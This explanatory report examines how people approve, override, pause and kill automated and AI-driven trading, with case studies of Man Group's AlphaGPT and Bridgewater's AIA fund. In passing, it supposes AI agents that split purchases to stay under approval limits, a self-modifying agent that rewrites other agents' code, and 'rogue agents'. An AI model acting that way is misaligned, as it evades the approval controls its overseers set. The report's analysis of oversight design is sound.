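# Human oversight of AI investment decisions: where people approve, override and shut down automated trading

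## Where a person can intervene between research and a completed trade

People oversee AI investment decisions by approving, changing or stopping what automated systems do with investors' money. Asset managers invest for pension funds, insurers and individual savers. They use AI to study companies, propose trades, rebalance portfolios (return them to their target proportions) and carry out orders. Automated trading is decades older than today's AI models, and many of the controls firms now apply to AI come from that earlier period.

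Four parties take part in an ordinary share purchase. The client owns the money and agrees with the asset manager on how to invest it. At the asset manager, a portfolio manager decides what to buy and a trader handles the order. The broker sends the order to the exchange, which matches it with sellers.

### What the system does and where the person stands

A system has an advisory role when it researches, ranks or proposes investments and a person decides and places the order. It has an execution role when the system itself places or manages orders in the market. The role does not depend on how sophisticated the software is. A simple program without AI can have an execution role, while the 44 AI agents described in *The Self-Driving Portfolio* (Ang, Azimbayev and Kim, 2026) together produce a memo that an investment committee approves or rejects.

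An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that carries out several steps towards a goal and can use tools, such as a database or a connection to a broker. Definitions differ on how much independence the word implies. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, written for FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, Ruppert defines agents as systems that complete tasks without human intervention. But his list of types includes "trade execution agents" that work under varying levels of human oversight, so a client can learn little from the word "agent" about who can stop a system.

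A human is "in the loop" when an action cannot go ahead until a person approves it, and "on the loop" when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, uses both terms in its consultation draft *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). The draft suggests having a human in the loop where accuracy matters more than speed, and describes a human on the loop as intervening at intervals or only when necessary.

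At the start of 2026, AI mostly did not yet trade independently in wholesale markets. *AI in Markets* (Lambert, 2026) reported that a practitioners' review by the Financial Markets Standards Board, an industry body, had concluded that AI was more embedded in firms' processes than before but did not yet operate autonomously in market-facing environments.

### From research to an approved order

Take a fund worth $500 million that is considering a $10 million purchase of one company's shares. At $50 each, that is 200,000 shares.

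At the research stage, an AI system may read company filings, forecast returns and rank shares. It may also decide how to divide a whole portfolio. Ang and his co-authors, who also co-founded a firm called Altbridge, built agents that divide a portfolio among 18 asset classes. Some agents estimate returns. Another 21 build competing portfolios, criticise one another's work and vote, and a final agent combines the results. A run takes minutes, while a team of specialists would need days or weeks.

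At this point a person can still change the data, the method and even the question. There is also plenty of time, since nobody has sent an order yet and an investment committee may meet only monthly or quarterly. But Ang and colleagues warn that a committee may approve the memo without examining the reasoning behind it. They suggest requiring members to record a response to each departure from policy that the memo flags.

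A person can next intervene when the fund decides whether to trade and how much. An AI system may propose both, for example by recommending a $10 million purchase to bring the holding to 2% of the fund. The portfolio manager can halve the amount, wait for a lower price or refuse. This can take minutes or days, and the only risk of waiting is that the price may move.

The conceptual paper *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) distinguishes a system's proposal from the executed trade and links them as *q* = Λ(*D*; *A*, *S*). Here *D* is the proposal, *q* is the executed trade, *A* is the system's freedom to act without approval, and *S* is the firm's ability to monitor and control it. Λ represents the approval rules, limits and checks between the proposal and the trade. Two firms whose systems make the same proposals could still trade at very different speeds and sizes because their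 Λ differs. Gong expects low to medium autonomy in portfolio management, where most decisions need explicit approval, and medium autonomy in narrowly defined trading mandates.

Once the portfolio manager enters the order, software called an order management system tracks it through to the client accounts. In the usual sequence, according to teaching slides by Osterrieder (2025), the software checks the order against compliance rules, and the order then goes to a broker, gets filled, and is recorded in the client accounts and the books. The compliance rules include lists of shares that the fund may not buy and caps on how much of one share it may hold.

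The software runs this check almost instantly, so a person matters mainly when an order fails it. If the fund has a 1.5% cap on any one share, a 2% purchase breaches it. The trader can click past the breach if the cap is a soft warning, but if it is a hard limit, either the order must shrink or someone with authority must change the cap. *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), from the futures and derivatives trade association FIA, recommends that staff independent of trading manage the process for setting position limits whenever possible. The advice concerns futures markets, but the reasoning also applies to shares, because a hard limit does little to restrain a trader who can raise it.

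### In the market

Sending an order for 200,000 shares all at once would probably push the price up. The trader therefore gives it to an execution algorithm, a program that splits a large order into small ones and chooses their timing, price and size. The trader might tell the algorithm to buy between 10:00 and 13:00 and pay no more than $50.50 a share. Until the trader releases the order, a person can still change any of these settings or the purchase itself.

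Once the purchase is released, an algorithm sending 200 shares per order would need 1,000 orders, or about one every eleven seconds for three hours. A trader could not meaningfully review each one. A person who was in the loop for the purchase is therefore on the loop for its execution, and automatic checks inspect each small order instead. Among other checks, FIA recommends a maximum order size and a limit on how far an order's price may stray from the current market price.

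During those three hours, the trader can still lower the price ceiling, slow the buying, or cancel whatever the algorithm has not yet bought. But they have no time to intervene in an order that is matched with a seller immediately. That order becomes a fill, meaning a completed purchase of some or all of the shares in it.

*Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes three common places for human oversight of AI agents in general. The agent may stop for approval before it acts, a person may review the result afterwards, or the agent may run freely until a risk signal, such as an irreversible step, makes it halt and ask. Reviewing afterwards is adequate for many office tasks, since a person can discard a bad draft. It is much weaker for share purchases, because the fund already owns the shares by the time anyone reviews the completed trade.

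Settlement, the exchange of shares for money, normally happens one business day after the trade in the United States. Buyer and seller are committed once the trade is made, so neither a person nor an AI system can use this interval to withdraw from a purchase that now seems a bad idea. Staff and software use the time to match records and assign the shares to the right client accounts. An AI system may help find mismatches, and a person can correct a booking mistake.

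### Cancelling, stopping and reversing

Suppose that bad news about the company breaks at 11:30, when the algorithm has bought 100,000 shares at an average of $50.10 and has 100,000 left to buy. The price falls to $49. The asset manager can now do four different things, though people often use the word "stop" for all of them.

| Act | What a person does | The 100,000 shares not yet bought | The 100,000 shares already bought |
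|---|---|---|---|
| Override | Changes or rejects this one decision; the system otherwise keeps running | The algorithm buys them on new terms, or not at all | The fund keeps them |
| Pause | Stops new trading for a time | Buying waits until a person lifts the pause | The fund keeps them |
| Kill switch | Uses an emergency control that cancels unexecuted orders and usually blocks new ones | The orders disappear, along with any others that the switch covers | The fund keeps them |
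| Unwind | Trades in the opposite direction to close the position | Unwinding does not cancel them; someone must do that separately | The fund sells them at the current price |

Only the unwind sells shares that the fund already owns. The fund paid $5.01 million for its first 100,000 shares. Selling them at $49 would bring in $4.9 million, a loss of $110,000 before fees, and a sale that large may push the price lower. Cancelling the unfilled half of the order avoids further purchases without such a loss. A few minutes' delay can therefore matter a good deal, because the order keeps filling and the fund can only get rid of the shares it has bought by selling them.

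Exchanges have limited power to undo trades. FIA describes rules under which a futures exchange can, within a set time, adjust or cancel trades made at clearly erroneous prices. It recommends that the exchange let trades stand wherever possible, adjust the price rather than cancel the trade, and cancel only in exceptional cases. Share exchanges have their own rules. In either market, if an AI system buys the wrong asset at a correct price, it has made an ordinary trade and the seller is entitled to keep the money.

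One intervention can also block another. Unwinding a position requires new orders, which a kill switch usually blocks, although FIA notes that some switches allow orders that reduce risk. If the fund was selling one share to pay for another, a kill switch that halts both orders may leave it partway between the old portfolio and the new one. Someone then has to judge the safest next step based on what the fund holds.

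The FSB uses "kill switch" more loosely, for anything from complete shutdown to a gradual return from automatic to human operation. A firm can therefore report having a kill switch in this sense without disclosing what happens to its open orders.

### What exactly the person approved

"A human approves it" can mean three different things. In the simplest case, a person approves a single trade, including the share, the size and the approximate price. They can compare the proposal with what they know that morning and refuse it without affecting anything else.

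A person may instead approve a limit within which the system trades. The portfolio manager might let it make purchases of up to $1 million without asking, thereby accepting a range of trades they have not seen. The FSB draft recommends controls of this kind for agents that carry out financial transactions, including approval by one or two people above a certain value. A $1 million threshold requires approval for the $10 million purchase if it applies to the purchase as a whole, but not if it applies to each order that reaches the exchange, because the algorithm's 200-share orders are worth about $10,000 each. An agent could also make eleven separate purchases of $900,000 without approval, unless the limit applies to the running total.

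At the broadest level, a person approves a strategy, which sets the method, the goals and the permitted investments that guide individual trades. The system that Ang and colleagues describe centers on an investment policy statement, a document that institutional investors already write for their human managers. Some of its terms are hard limits, such as the list of permitted asset classes and a 6% ceiling on tracking error, a measure of how far the portfolio's returns diverge from a benchmark's. Others are targets that the agents may miss if they explain why. In a trial run in March 2026, the agents proposed a portfolio with expected volatility (the usual size of swings in its returns) of 7.54%, below the target range of 8–12%. The design calls for the memo to flag such a miss for the committee.

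Approving a strategy also has a weakness that approving a single trade does not, because the strategy may change afterwards. One agent in the same system compares past forecasts with results and rewrites the other agents' instructions and code. Ang and colleagues require human approval for changes above a set level of importance and do not let the agent change the policy statement. Smaller changes are made automatically and logged. Many small changes could add up to a large one, so a committee would have to read the log to know whether it is still running the strategy it approved.

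The phrase "human in the loop" is incomplete unless it is clear which decision it refers to. A fund may have a committee in the loop for its strategy, a portfolio manager in the loop for purchases above $1 million, and a trader on the loop for the orders that carry out those purchases.

### Why each party has its own stop control

Only the asset manager knows what a trade was for. A broker or an exchange that receives an order for 200,000 shares cannot tell whether the portfolio manager wanted that many or typed one zero too many. The asset manager can also act across all its brokers at once, which no single broker can do. The asset manager should therefore have the most precise control, which is the ability to cancel one purchase without affecting the rest of the fund's trading.

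Brokers may need to intervene to protect themselves, because a customer's runaway system can leave them exposed to trades that the customer cannot pay for, and they cannot assume the customer will notice in time. FIA's *Order Handling Risk Management Recommendations for Executing Brokers* (2012) proposed that brokers be able to see fills, cancel working orders individually or in groups, and disable a trading platform. The 2024 guidance adds that a customer should not be able to override a kill switch that its broker has used. Otherwise, the system that caused the problem, or people who still trust it, could restart trading.

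An exchange has to protect everyone else who trades there, so it can reject an order that is too large for the market to absorb, even if the manager and broker both accept it. It can also act when a firm can't reach its own controls. If the asset manager's connection fails, orders already waiting at the exchange can still be filled, and the trader may have no working screen to cancel them from. Some exchanges offer to cancel a firm's waiting orders automatically when they detect a lost connection. FIA wants firms to be free to decline this service, because a sudden cancellation can add to risk.

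The client usually has the least information about a trade and gets it last. A pension fund may learn of the purchase from a periodic report, long after settlement, and it cannot cancel an order at the exchange. It can intervene earlier in the process by narrowing what the manager may buy, forbidding certain uses of AI in their agreement, or taking its money elsewhere.

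## Man Group and Bridgewater: approving strategies instead of individual trades

Some asset managers trade too much for anyone to approve each trade. Man Group, an investment firm with more than $225 billion under management, trades about $9 trillion of assets a year, according to FIA's *Man Group's Forterre* (2026), which covers a talk by the firm's chief financial officer. That is roughly $36 billion every working day. The firm is best known for systematic strategies, in which a computer applies written rules. A committee approves new rules before the firm uses them to trade clients' money, and AI agents now write some of these rules.

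Bridgewater Associates, an American hedge fund firm with about $102 billion, has gone further. One of its funds bases its investment decisions mainly on machine learning, software that works out its own rules from data.

### From a written idea to live trading at Man Group

Man Group's system, AlphaGPT, belongs to Man Numeric, a Boston unit that uses quantitative methods to invest in shares. "Alpha" is investors' word for returns above the market's. The system produces signals, which are rules for predicting which shares will do better than others. Ziang Fang, a senior portfolio manager at Man Numeric, described its steps in an article for the firm, *What AI Can (and Can't Yet) Do for Alpha*, and then in an interview, AI Street's *Inside Man Group's AlphaGPT*. Gary Collier, Man Group's chief technology officer, described much the same steps on Bloomberg's Odd Lots podcast in July 2026. The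 Transcript Desk published that conversation as *One of the World's Largest Hedge Funds on Its 86x Growth*.

The agents first read academic papers and datasets and consider which economic ideas are worth testing. People influence this stage by preparing the data beforehand. Tushara Fernando, the firm's head of data and AI, gave the example of credit-card records. A model can process the rows and columns without understanding what they represent, so staff add a plain-English note explaining that each row records a purchase in a shop. A wrong note could mislead every agent that used the data.

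Suppose an agent reads those records and proposes that when a retailer's card sales rise unusually fast, its shares will rise over the following month. The agent has to state this hypothesis and explain why it makes economic sense before any agent writes code. The reason might be that investors don't learn about the extra sales until the company reports its results. Other agents then write the code, fetch market data and run a backtest, a simulation of how the rule would have performed in the past. Further agents evaluate the earlier agents' work.

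If the backtest shows that shares in such retailers usually fell, a researcher could reverse the rule to sell those shares and think of a new reason to expect the fall. Man Numeric forbids both people and agents from doing this, Fang told AI Street, because changing the hypothesis after seeing the results risks data mining, which means searching past data until some pattern turns up by chance.

Fang said that people stay in the loop throughout and review every step, and that developers inspect the code line by line before the firm implements it. But according to AI Street's introduction to the interview, the agents propose signals, code them and run backtests before any person sees the output. Both descriptions can be true if people review the steps afterwards, which is possible because each agent logs the reason for every choice. In that case, the agents do the research on their own, and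 the move from research to trading is the first step that has to wait for a person.

Reading the code can uncover a rule that uses information before it was available, such as a trade dated February that depends on sales figures published in March. It helps much less with a rule that is coded correctly but did well by luck.

A signal that passes this review goes to an investment committee, which sets the thresholds it must meet before it is used in trading. WatersTechnology's *Man Group sees alpha-generating strategies from agentic AI* reported that Collier told a conference in London that human committees still vet the strategies and that the agents' ideas do not go straight to the market. "I wouldn't call it autopilot," Fang said of the system, according to Hedgeweek.

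Once a signal is live, monitoring tools compare its performance with the research and track its expected decay, the gradual loss of profit as a pattern weakens or other investors find it. Collier said that the firm always wants to be able to explain why a trade happened, and that it typically holds positions for days, weeks or months. These long holding periods give people time to investigate a signal that is going wrong, which they would not have if the firm traded every second.

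### How many signals the committee has approved

Collier said on the podcast that, at the last count, he thought 15 or 20 models had gone from an AI's idea to the committee's approval. The number seemed higher a year earlier, when Hedgeweek, summarising a Bloomberg report, wrote that the committee had already approved several dozen of AlphaGPT's signals for live trading. Bloomberg Law's *Man Group Says Agentic AI Is Now Devising Quant Trading Signals* (2025) dates the Bloomberg report to July 2025.

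The two men may have been counting different things. One trading model can combine several signals, so several dozen signals might make 15 or 20 models. Collier may also have left out signals the firm had since retired. He did not use the name AlphaGPT, so he may have been describing a different set of projects. Neither he nor Fang explained the difference, and the two figures are not enough to conclude that the committee has become stricter or that approved signals have failed.

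Either number is small enough for a committee to consider each case properly. That could change, because AlphaGPT can produce a workable research concept in minutes, where a person needs days. Fang's team had it repeat research on datasets that people had already analysed, and it was much faster and found ideas they had missed. He said that a reader probably could not tell its work from a person's, except that the formatting was more consistent. Reviewers who used to spot weak research by its untidy presentation will get less help from that. (Later sections take up the experiments on how carefully people review a machine's proposals.)

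### Why the committee needs to know about the failures

Backtests usually report a Sharpe ratio, which measures return against risk:

Sharpe ratio = (average return − return on cash) ÷ volatility

A strategy that returns 9% a year when cash pays 4%, with annual volatility of 10%, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5. A ratio of 1.0 over ten years would interest most investment committees.

A worthless signal has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, but its backtest will usually show a higher or lower figure by chance. The standard error, which measures the typical size of this deviation, is about 1 divided by the square root of the number of years of data, or 0.32 for ten years. A Sharpe ratio of 1.0 over ten years is therefore more than three standard errors above zero, and only about one in 1,300 worthless signals would reach it.

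If agents test 1,000 worthless signals, though, the best Sharpe ratio will on average be 3.24 standard errors above zero. With a standard error of 0.32, that is a Sharpe ratio of about 1.0. The chance that at least one of the 1,000 reaches 1.0 is slightly better than even. A committee that sees only the winner's impressive backtest cannot tell from it that the signal is useless.

The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of signals, again with ten years of data. The last column gives the Sharpe ratio a committee would have to require to keep the chance of approving at least one worthless signal at 5%.

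| Worthless signals tested | Average Sharpe ratio of the best one | Sharpe ratio to demand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.79 | 1.04 |
| 1,000 | 1.03 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 1.22 | 1.40 |

These figures assume that the signals are independent, meaning that one signal's result doesn't help predict another's. Real research ideas overlap. An agent might test card sales over 20, 25 and 30 days and get three nearly identical backtests. A thousand overlapping signals may offer no more chances of a lucky result than 100 independent ones, and the best would then average about 0.8. The calculation also assumes that returns are roughly bell-shaped and unrelated from one period to the next. A committee can therefore use the calculation as a guide to the size of the problem, but the committee needs to know how similar the ideas were as well as how many there were.

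The same arithmetic explains the ban on flipping signals. If researchers may reverse any rule that lost money, every negative Sharpe ratio becomes positive. The average worthless signal then shows a ratio of about 0.25 after ten years instead of zero, even before anyone picks the best signals.

A longer data history reduces the role of luck. FIA reported that Man Group's agents search 40 years of data for predictors of performance. Over 40 years, the best of 1,000 worthless signals would have an average Sharpe ratio of only about 0.5, although a pattern from the 1980s may not hold in today's markets. Luck matters more with newer kinds of data, such as card records, which often cover only a few years. With four years of data, the best of the 1,000 would average about 1.6. Man Group evaluated more than 220 new datasets in 2025, according to FIA. Testing five ideas on each would require more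 than 1,000 tests.

If the committee raises its threshold, it rejects more good signals along with the bad ones. A signal with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.7 would pass a threshold of 0.52 about seven times in ten, but a threshold of 1.23 only about once in twenty. The committee therefore also needs evidence from outside the backtest, such as the written economic reason. An idea that made sense before anyone tested it is more likely to be real than one picked only because it had the best backtest out of a thousand.

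But the written reason is weaker protection when a language model writes it. The model's training data covers past markets, and perhaps which strategies worked in them, so the model may propose a rule before the backtest when its training data already contained the outcome. Academic papers have a similar drawback as a source of ideas, since researchers tend to publish the patterns that worked. Fang said his team ran into lookahead bias (the use of information from after the supposed date of a trade), multiple testing and hallucination (made-up output). McCombs School of Business' *Keeping Humans in the Loop* suggests concentrating validation on less-covered parts of the market, where the training data is less likely to contain the answer, and concedes that careful design reduces the problem without removing it.

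Agents make it easier for a committee to find out how many ideas were tried before one was proposed. AlphaGPT's logs should allow someone to count every attempt, including the abandoned ones, whereas a human researcher may try forty ideas over a year, forget most of them and present the next as if it were the first. In these interviews, however, neither Fang nor Collier said how many ideas the agents tested to find the approved ones, or whether the committee raises its thresholds as that number grows.

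Live trading provides data that no agent could have searched beforehand, but the data accumulate slowly. After one year, the standard error of a Sharpe ratio is about 1.0. A worthless signal has an even chance of beating cash in that year, and a signal with a true ratio of 1.0 will fall short of cash about one year in six. The good signal's expected Sharpe ratio is two standard errors above zero only after four years.

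The committee can learn faster about its own judgement than about any particular signal. If it approved 20 independent signals, the standard error of their average Sharpe ratio after one year would be only about 0.22. Suppose that average was 1.0 in the backtests and 0.1 in live trading. The committee still could not tell which signals were worthless, but it would have good reason to think it had been approving lucky results, and to stop approving new signals until it knew why.

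### Bridgewater's artificial investor

Bridgewater used computers to make investment decisions long before the current AI models existed. In what it calls an expert system, people work out how economies and markets behave, and computers apply their rules consistently. At its AI division, AIA Labs (AIA stands for "artificial investment associate"), people instead train the machine that determines the rules (Institutional Investor, 2026).

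The firm set up the division in 2023 under Greg Jensen, one of its chief investment officers. Late that year it began testing the strategy with about $100 million inside Pure Alpha, its main fund, and on 1 July 2024 it began trading client money in a separate fund. Basak (2024), in *Bridgewater starts $2 billion fund that uses machine learning for decision-making*, reported that the fund combined the firm's own technology with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity, and that it started with almost $2 billion from more than half a dozen clients. Bridgewater puts the amount raised by 1 July lower, at $1.6 billion.

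The trial was one form of review before clients committed their money. Basak's sources said it was meant to make sure the technology worked. A trial of several months with real money can show whether data arrive on time and orders match the model's decisions, but it shows little about investment skill because the standard error of a Sharpe ratio over seven months is about 1.3. Bridgewater also asked the system economic questions, such as what would happen to asset prices if Donald Trump won the 2024 election and raised tariffs on Chinese goods.

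According to Basak, Jensen said people would help with risk management, obtaining data and executing trades. Investors often asked him how Bridgewater would keep the machine from getting out of control. He acknowledged that large language models hallucinate and do not know what greed and fear are, or what is likely to cause what. The Wealth Advisor, retelling Jensen's pre-launch interview with Business Insider, wrote that people would keep control of risk management and have a manual kill switch. It also described AI as driving the whole process, including the execution of trades. This seems to conflict with Basak's report that people would help with execution, so it is unclear whether a person sees an order before it goes to the market.

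In *AIA Labs*, its description of the division, Bridgewater says that the systems record their reasoning, which people can question and use to find errors. The description does not mention a kill switch. According to its risk statement, AI tools may make investment decisions directly once the firm has determined that the use and the oversight are consistent with its obligations. Bridgewater also warns in the statement that some errors may be discovered only after a tool is in use.

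Bridgewater has not disclosed in that description who may use the kill switch or when, and the two press reports do not include this information either. A client reading all three would not learn whether one person can use it alone, what size of loss or kind of behaviour would justify using it, or whether someone would also sell the fund's existing holdings, which can be expensive. The firm may have told its clients more in private. Bridgewater's *Greg Jensen*, a page about his work, lists a September 2026 interview with The Information that covered "human-driven risk controls", but the entry gives no details of them.

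The fund has a good reason to keep part of this secret, because if other traders knew, for example, that it would sell everything after a 10% loss, they could sell first and push prices further against it. That reason does not apply to disclosing who has the authority to stop the system. Jensen runs both the fund and AIA Labs, so it would be useful to know whether anyone who does not report to him has that authority. FIA's advice that people outside trading should manage position limits is based on the same concern.

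### The fund's size and results

The latest figures come from Hedgeweek's *Bridgewater's Pure Alpha up 18.4% YTD as macro strategy rebounds* (2026), which relies on a Reuters report. The AI fund, now called AIA Macro, gained 16.4% in 2026 up to 29 September and managed more than $4.5 billion. Its annualised return since late 2023 was 13.2%, over a period that appears to include the trial inside Pure Alpha. The figures come from one unnamed person familiar with them.

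Pure Alpha, in which people play a larger part in making the rules, gained 18.4% in the first nine months of 2026. By the middle of the year, Pure Alpha and the AI fund had each gained 8.1%, according to Sen (2026) in *Bridgewater's flagship macro fund gains 8.1% in first half amid market volatility*. In 2025, Pure Alpha gained 34%, while the AI fund gained 11% according to Institutional Investor and 11.9% according to Sen.

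Reports of the fund's size also vary. Fortune (2026) wrote in January that the fund had raised more than $5 billion, and later in the year it managed about $4.5 billion. The gap does not by itself show that the fund has shrunk, because money raised does not account for client withdrawals.

Less than three years of returns is too short a record to show whether the machine has skill. Institutional Investor lists the fund as "AIA Labs 15". If the 15 stands for a target volatility of 15%, as the 18 in Pure Alpha's full name stands for 18%, the fund's average annual return has a standard error of about nine percentage points. A fund with no skill could have done this well. The results are even weaker evidence about the controls, because a kill switch matters most in a crisis, and a fund can make money for years without needing to use one.

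### What people can still change after approval

The people who approve a signal at Man Group can see nearly everything that will determine its trades. They have its hypothesis, code and backtest, and the signal should keep following the rule they approved. People at Bridgewater can examine the system, its reasoning and its record, much as they would when hiring a portfolio manager, but they can't review in advance how it will interpret new events.

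The difference would show in a sudden market fall. Hedgeweek reported that a sharp sell-off in AI-related shares in July 2026 forced some hedge funds to unwind technology positions. A signal based on card sales contains no information about such an event, so it would continue as before unless someone at Man Group noticed that conditions had changed and decided to pause it. Bridgewater's system might read the news and change its positions on its own. The person watching would then have to judge quickly whether the change was sensible, and much of the evidence would be the system's own explanation.

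Man Group's arrangement should also make it easier to intervene narrowly. If one of 20 separate models fails, the firm can in principle switch it off and let the other 19 trade. Fang described the tools that would detect the failure, but not who decides to stop a signal or whether a certain loss stops it automatically. At Bridgewater, people who control risk could presumably reduce the fund's positions without shutting it down. In its public description, the firm does not say whether they can also reject a single trade they think is wrong.

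The two firms may also differ in how long an approval stays valid. Developers at Man Numeric inspect the code before implementation, so someone could inspect a signal again if its code changed. Bridgewater describes AIA's systems as learning continuously, including from their own live performance, so the system that manages the fund today may differ considerably from the one the firm tested with $100 million in 2023. Bridgewater's description does not include a rule that a person must approve large changes, as Ang and colleagues require.

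## Asset managers' trading desks: which orders still go to a trader

After a committee has approved a model or a portfolio manager has approved a purchase, the order goes to the asset manager's trading desk, which carries it out. For each order, the desk chooses the broker, speed and method, and decides how much attention a trader should give it. Desks commonly let software send small orders in heavily traded shares straight to an execution algorithm, and keep large or unusual orders for a trader.

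A trader is therefore on the loop for the orders that the software sends by itself, and in the loop for the others.

### How a desk sorts its orders

Whether an order goes to a trader depends mainly on its size compared with average daily volume, the number of the company's shares that usually trade in a day. A fund that wants to buy a large part of that volume has to offer higher prices to attract enough sellers. Other traders may also notice the fund's buying and buy shares before it finishes.

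Desks usually also consider volatility and the spread, which is the gap between the highest price a buyer is offering and the lowest price a seller will accept. A wide spread makes every small purchase expensive, and high volatility means the price could move a long way before the algorithm finishes. News matters because a takeover bid or a profit warning makes past volume and volatility poor guides to today's.

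Compliance staff keep a restricted list of companies. The firm may not trade some of them at all, for example because an employee has inside information. The software should block these orders, because a trader's skill doesn't help with them. Other companies on the list only require permission. For instance, the firm might need permission to buy more shares of a company if it already owns almost 5%, because US rules require investors to disclose holdings above that level.

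The earlier purchase of 200,000 shares at $50 each would be 0.5% of a day's trading in a large company with a daily volume of 40 million shares. In a small company that trades 1.33 million shares a day, the same $10 million order would be 15%. The limits below are illustrative, and each firm sets its own.

| Test | Limit for automatic handling | Large company | Small company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order size | 5% of average daily volume | 0.5%, passes | 15%, fails |
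| Spread | 0.10% of the price | 0.02%, passes | 0.20%, fails |
| Volatility | Typical daily move of 3% | 1.5%, passes | 2.5%, passes |
| News | No announcement due before the order is finished | None due, passes | Results due tomorrow morning, fails |
| Restricted list | Company not on the list | Passes | Passes |

The software sends the order for the large company's shares to an algorithm and the order for the small company's shares to a trader. An algorithm buying steadily from 10:00 to 13:00 would account for about 1% of the trading in the large company's shares during those hours, but about a third of the trading in the small company's.

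A common rule of thumb gives a rough idea of what is at stake:

price impact ≈ daily volatility × √(order size ÷ average daily volume)

The estimated impact on a $10 million purchase is about 0.11%, or $11,000, for the large company and about 0.97%, or $97,000, for the small one. Actual costs can differ considerably from these estimates, but the gap explains why a desk treats the two orders differently.

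The trader handling the small company's order could buy more slowly. At 10% of the market's volume, the purchase would take a day and a half, so the fund would still be buying when the results came out. The trader could instead look for a block trade, a large purchase negotiated privately. If they found an investor willing to sell 100,000 shares at the current price, the impact of buying the rest would be about $34,000, a saving of $63,000. On the large company's order, a trader could save at most about $11,000 of impact.

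The sorting works only if the desk adds up related orders first. Four funds at the same firm might each want to buy 4% of a company's daily trading volume. Each order would pass the 5% test, even though the firm as a whole would be buying 16%.

### Taking an order back from an algorithm

Traders call the full order for 200,000 shares the parent order. The algorithm sends it to the market in small pieces, called child orders. Suppose the trader gives the order for the small company's shares to a slow algorithm. By 11:00 it has bought 30,000 shares and has child orders for another 2,000 waiting at the exchange. The price then jumps 3%.

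The trader cancels the parent order. The algorithm stops creating child orders and asks the exchange to cancel the 2,000 shares still waiting, but a seller may fill some of them before the request arrives. The trader has to wait for confirmation before buying the remaining 170,000 shares another way. If they agree a block trade for all 170,000 before then, the fund could end up with 202,000 shares.

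Once the cancellation is complete, the trader can override the algorithm by choosing another one, calling a broker, or asking the portfolio manager whether the purchase still makes sense at the higher price.

To do any of this, the trader has to notice the problem. A trader with 200 orders on a screen cannot follow each one, so the desk needs alerts, for example when a share moves much further than the rest of the market or when the algorithm makes up too much of the trading in that share. The software can also pause the algorithm automatically and return the order to the trader, who is then in the loop for the rest of the purchase.

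Taking an order back from the algorithm can also make the result worse. A trader who does this every time the price rises may pay more later. The desk can check for this by recording the price each time a trader steps in and comparing what the trader paid with an estimate of what the algorithm would have paid.

### Acadian's mix of automation and traders

Acadian, a Boston firm founded in 1986, invests by systematic methods, as Man Numeric does. It managed about $233 billion at the end of June 2026, according to Acadian Asset Management's *About Us*. Lyudvig (2026), in *AI Expands Scope of Buy-Side Trading*, interviewed its deputy chief investment officer, Alex Voitenok, about how AI-driven execution and automation work with human oversight. ("Buy side" is the industry's term for firms that invest money, as opposed to the banks and brokers that serve them.)

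Voitenok oversees portfolio construction and investment data as well as trading, according to Acadian Asset Management's *Alexandre Voitenok*. Putting one person in charge of both portfolios and trading can reduce the number of difficult orders. A systematic manager can build expected trading costs into the model that chooses the portfolio, so it proposes a smaller purchase of the small company's shares or spreads the purchase over a week. Each day's order may then be small enough for an algorithm to handle.

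In July 2026, Acadian Asset Management announced the appointment of a new trader for its Asian team, alongside a portfolio manager and a sales director (*Acadian Strengthens Asia Presence Amid Rising Demand for Systematic Solutions*, 2026). The appointment suggests that the firm still sees a use for traders, but it is little evidence of how the desk divides its work.

Acadian Asset Management has also been recruiting people to build AI agents. Its April job advertisement, *Investment AI Engineer* (2026), describes "human-in-the-loop agentic systems" for research and portfolio work. That work happens before an order reaches the trading desk, so the advertisement is not evidence that agents place Acadian's trades.

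When an asset manager uses a broker's algorithm, the broker also makes choices that the manager's trader may not see. One is routing, the choice of exchange for each order. In a comment letter to the SEC, the US securities regulator, Acadian Asset Management described the stakes in brokers' routing decisions as material. At the time, 14 of the 16 US share exchanges had some pricing that depended on volume. A broker could therefore have a financial reason to send more orders to one exchange even when a client would get a better result on another. The asset manager's trader can compare brokers' results and move business elsewhere, but this oversight happens after the trades.

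### The case for leaving routine orders to machines

An algorithm can react to price changes far faster than a trader, and it handles the same order the same way however busy the day is. This consistency also makes brokers easier to compare, because differences in their results depend less on which trader handled an order.

The greatest benefit of automation may be the time it frees for difficult orders. Suppose five traders receive 1,000 orders a day and spend three minutes on each. That is ten hours of work per trader, but the US share market is open for only six and a half. If software handles 900 of the orders, each trader has 20 left and can spend almost 20 minutes on each.

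A-Team Insight's *Challenging the Status Quo* describes an industry conference session where Stuart Lawrence, who runs share trading for Europe, the Middle East and Africa at UBS Asset Management, discussed this change. The session's message was that firms had already automated large parts of the buy-side workflow and were now building adaptive AI deeper into execution. In a forecast for 2026 in The TRADE, a trading magazine, Janus Henderson bond trader Stephan Aguirre wrote that he expects machine learning to find patterns that traditional models miss and to speed up decisions, but he did not include results from a trading desk.

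In a question-and-answer piece for a New York conference run by Alpha Events, the interviewee said that algorithms are better at splitting orders and controlling execution during the day, but that people are still needed to recognise a change of regime, when the market behaves so differently that past patterns are no longer useful. On this view, an order that suited an algorithm at 10:00 may need a trader at 11:00, even though its size has not changed.

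### The case for keeping traders

Traders expect to keep their jobs for some time, St. Clair (2026) reports in *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts*, which covers Invesco, Neuberger Berman, Franklin Templeton and other firms. The traders cited the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. They have an obvious interest in this conclusion, so their reasons need checking on their merits.

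Relationships matter most when traders can't see who is willing to trade. The investor who might sell 100,000 shares of the small company probably has no order at the exchange, since displaying one would push the price down. A broker may know of that investor and call a trader who has been discreet in the past. An algorithm that searches only visible orders would miss the opportunity. But the broker learns from the call that the fund is buying, and the price may rise if the broker tells others.

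Thin markets are a stronger reason to use a trader, especially for bonds. Many corporate bonds do not trade on a typical day, so average daily volume helps little in sorting orders. Bond traders often send a request for quote, which asks several dealers for a price, and check lists of bonds that dealers want to buy or sell. LSEG's *The Buy-side Trading Desk of the Future* notes that requests for quote have since spread to less heavily traded shares. Software can send the requests and accept the best price, but a trader is more useful when only one dealer replies, or when the best price is far from the last trade for no known reason.

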